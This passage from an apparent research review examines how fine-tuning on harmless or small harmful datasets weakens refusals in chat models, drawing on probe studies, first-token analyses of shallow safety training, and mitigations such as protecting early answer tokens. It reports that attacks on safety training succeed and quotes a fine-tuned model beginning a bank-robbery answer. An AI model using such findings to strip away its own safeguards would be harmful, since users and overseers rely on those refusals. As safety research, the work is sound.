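An aligned model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so $r$ could represent either harmfulness or refusal. To distinguish the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the last token of the request, the states for the answered harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the template, they were more like those for answered harmless requests. The refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. The state at the end of the request therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the state at the end of the template seems to reflect whether the model will refuse it.

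Zhao and colleagues also asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Steering along the harmfulness direction, which they took from the end of the request, changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", and they concluded that this direction doesn't change the model's judgement. But the steering may have favoured "No" because it is also a word of refusal. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the team accepted that the refusal direction may produce words of refusal without representing a true decision to refuse.

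### Which runs weakened refusal

The best evidence on harmless data comes from *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, by Cao, Lyu and colleagues (November 2026). They used LoRA to fine-tune seven chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets with three random seeds each, for a total of 105 runs. Another 15 runs used an eighth model with a different architecture, and 18 used full fine-tuning on two of the original seven.

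The researchers tested each model on 288 harmful requests and had a language model judge the answers. An answer counted as compliance if it contained substantive content aimed at fulfilling the request, even in part. They classed a run as weakening refusal if compliance rose by at least ten percentage points. The table covers the 105 LoRA runs on the seven main models.

| Training data | Runs that weakened refusal | Median rise in compliance |
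|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (coding instructions) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3 of 21 | About 0 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 | About 0 |

Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank, both before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on GSM8K. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, it began its answer with "1. Plan the heist".

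The contrast agrees with Eiras and colleagues' finding that ordinary task formats are fairly safe. It can't show what makes them safe, because the datasets differ in subject, answer length and layout all at once. The same kind of data can also affect models differently. All three GSM8K runs that weakened refusal used OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points, and the study doesn't explain why this model differed.

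The random seed could matter almost as much as the dataset. After training on Code-Alpaca, Qwen3-14B complied with 10.1%, 13.2% or 35.8% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. This 26-point spread was the largest among the LoRA runs. With full fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance ranged from 53.5% to 84.4%, a spread of 31 points, or 24 by a second judge's scores. Full fine-tuning adds no randomly initialized weights, so much of this spread may come from which examples each run used or from their order. Cao and colleagues didn't test these possibilities separately.

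### What a frozen probe measures

To see what had happened inside these models, Cao and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a state by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

Each probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ were fitted using only the aligned model, so that harmful requests scored higher than harmless ones. Each layer had two probes, one at the last token of the request and one at the last token of the template. The probes were then applied unchanged to every fine-tuned version.

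A frozen probe tests whether harmfulness is still readable from the fine-tuned model's states in the same way as before. A new probe fitted to each fine-tuned model could adapt if fine-tuning had rearranged this information, so it would show only that harmfulness is still readable somewhere in the states.

The AUROC is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It can stay near 1 even when the two groups move much closer together, so the researchers also measured the distance between them:

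$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score of harmful} - \text{mean score of harmless}}{\text{typical spread within each group}}$$

Dividing the fine-tuned model's $d'$ by the aligned model's gives the share of the separation that remains. Each result is a median over most of the layers in the second half of the model.

### The request and the end of the template

At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in all 138 models. Fine-tuning moved the models' internal states, but the distance between harmful and harmless requests along the probe's direction stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 times its original size, even in a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

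The last token of the template gave a very different result.

| Median share of separation remaining | Runs that weakened refusal | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Request, frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Template, frozen probe | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Template, newly fitted probe | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Template, frozen probe for request length | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The more compliance rose, the less separation remained between harmful and harmless requests at the template token, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all 138 models. In the runs that weakened refusal, the aligned model's dividing line put a median of 39% of harmful requests on the harmless side at this token, but at most 3% at the end of the request.

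Fine-tuning shifted the scores of harmful requests only. On a scale where the aligned model's average score is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, the bank robbery request scored 1.02 at the template before fine-tuning, 0.52 after Alpaca and 1.01 after GSM8K. Across the models with weakened refusal, the median score was 0.39 for harmful requests the model answered and 0.62 for those it still refused. At the end of the request, the answered ones still scored 0.95. The aligned model's scores predicted poorly which requests would be answered, so these weren't mainly borderline cases from the start.

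The last two rows of the table qualify this result. A newly fitted probe recovered some of the lost separation, so fine-tuning partly rearranged the information at the template and partly reduced it. The probe that distinguishes long requests from short ones also got worse there, so some of the change at this token is a general effect of training on new answers, since the model computes the start of every answer there. But the harmfulness probe lost much more than the length probe in runs that weakened refusal, and less in the others.

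The near-perfect scores at the request are partly due to the test, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different public collections, which makes them easier to tell apart. On requests from new sources, even the aligned models' AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.96 for harmful against ordinary requests. In the runs that weakened refusal, the frozen probe kept 84% of its separation at the request and 46% at the template. So fine-tuning may weaken the distinction at the request, but it weakens it far more at the template.

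### Decodable does not mean used

A probe can show that a state contains information, but not that the model uses it. For example, the length probe worked well on the aligned models, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94 at the template, but this is no evidence that the models refuse a request because of its length.

Lee and colleagues give a more direct reason for caution. They applied a frozen probe to six models after fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples. The probe usually still scored harmful requests above harmless ones, but its original threshold often failed to separate them. They also tested three of the pretrained models that the chat models were built on. Probes separated the same requests almost as well in these models, which had no safety training (AUROC 0.907 to 0.944), as in the aligned versions (0.946 to 0.976). A model can therefore represent the difference between harmful and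 harmless requests without having learned to refuse the harmful ones.

Cao and colleagues' results rule out one version of forgetting, in which fine-tuning erases the distinction that the aligned model's probe detects. They don't prove that the change at the template causes the loss of refusals. A causal link is plausible, because Arditi and colleagues changed refusals in aligned models by changing states along a very similar direction. But Cao and colleagues didn't reverse the drift in their fine-tuned models to see whether the refusals came back.

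In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training, then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples. When they copied the last layer's state at the start of the answer from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, the model's preference for refusal over compliance at the first token recovered by 96.9%. They conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change.

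Copying the safe model's last-layer state into the fine-tuned model does not show that the damage began in that layer. The model calculates the first token's probabilities directly from this state, so copying it nearly copies the safe model's choice of first token, wherever the damage began. In Cao and colleagues' models, the runs that weakened refusal began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers.

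### The first words of an answer

The last token of the template is where the model chooses its first word, and evidence from models' outputs also suggests that safety training works mostly on the first few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared aligned models with the pretrained models behind them. They gave both models the same harmful requests and answers, then measured at each token how much the models' predictions for the next one differed. Their measure was the KL divergence:

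$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} p_{\text{aligned}}(v) \log \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v)}{p_{\text{pretrained}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$, and the result is zero when the two models make the same prediction. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Safety training had changed how the models start an answer much more than how they continue a harmful one.

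The opening words of a refusal can be enough to keep the rest of a reply safe, even without safety training. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when given "I apologize, but I cannot" as the start of its reply. It had already learned from ordinary text that people who write such words don't usually go on to help. Safety training can therefore produce safe answers by teaching the model little more than how to begin a refusal.

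This limit is avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of safety training that suppressed unsafe answers about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training at tokens 20 to 100. Refusals can also fail after the first words. Guo and colleagues found that one model often gave harmful answers after an opening refusal.

Qi and colleagues then measured the loss and gradients at each token while fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Both were largest for the first few tokens of the answers. The attack success rate (the share of answers that a GPT-4 judge rated harmful) rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

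Ordinary data produced large gradients on the first tokens too. The aligned model tends to open with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the dialogue summaries and database queries in the training data have no such opening. The researchers suggest that correcting these openings also disturbs the openings of refusals. The attack success rate was 22.1% after ten updates on dialogue summaries and only 25.5% after more than 600.

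To test whether the first tokens were responsible, they changed the training loss to keep the first five tokens of each answer close to the aligned model's predictions. They also started with very small updates and increased their size over the first ten steps. The table gives the attack success rate on Llama-2-7b-Chat with each change alone and with both. For this test, they extended the obedient-agent data to 100 examples.

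| Training method | Harmful examples | Obedient-agent data | Dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 79.5% | 23.4% |
| Small first updates | 89.4% | 44.8% | 3.8% |
| Protected first tokens | 29.1% | 69.6% | 23.1% |
| Both | 4.6% | 8.1% | 3.2% |

For harmful examples, most of the improvement came from protecting the first tokens, which is good evidence for the explanation. For dialogue summaries, this protection had almost no effect by itself, while keeping the first updates small prevented nearly all the damage. For the obedient-agent data, both measures were necessary. Protecting the first tokens has no effect at the very start of training, when the model hasn't yet moved away from the aligned version, so a few large updates can do the damage before the protection begins to work.

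Changes to the first words of a response can't fully explain the loss of refusals, because Xie and colleagues' two-stage method still succeeded when they protected the first tokens in this way. Qi and colleagues trained a model to return to a refusal after the start of a harmful answer, which extended its safety training well beyond the opening. Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries then hardly affected its attack success rate (2.1%), but fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still raised it to 55.2%.

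### What this explains about small datasets

If refusals depend heavily on the first word of the response, a small dataset doesn't need to change much in the model to undo them. The model always computes that word at the same place in the template, so ten examples on different subjects can all affect how it does so.

This may also help explain why the damage spreads to other subjects. Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal direction is more consistent across kinds of harm than the harmfulness direction. They suggest that training on one kind of request can therefore weaken refusals of others, though they haven't tested this.

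The change at the template also happens early, before most of the change in the model's answers. Cao and colleagues checked 40 of their LoRA runs after 25 of the 200 updates. In the 22 that ended with weakened refusal, the probe's separation had already fallen to a median of 0.50 of its original value, close to its final 0.45, while compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples for 25 updates raised the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 6.2% to 75.4%. It also damaged the model more broadly, lowering its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 2.4%.

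None of this shows why one set of ten examples works better than another. Cao and colleagues trained each model on 1,600 examples and first checked it after 200. They didn't deliberately vary the order of the examples or how often an answer repeats, so their results don't show whether the obedient-agent dataset works because it gives the model a new identity, because its answers are similar, or for another reason.

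For that dataset, frozen probes could still show whether Llama-2-7b-Chat refuses after the worst shuffle or only agrees to comply without following through. If it still refuses, the representations of harmful requests at the end of the template should stay close to their original position. If it only agrees without following through, they should have moved towards the harmless side, much as they probably do after training in the original order.
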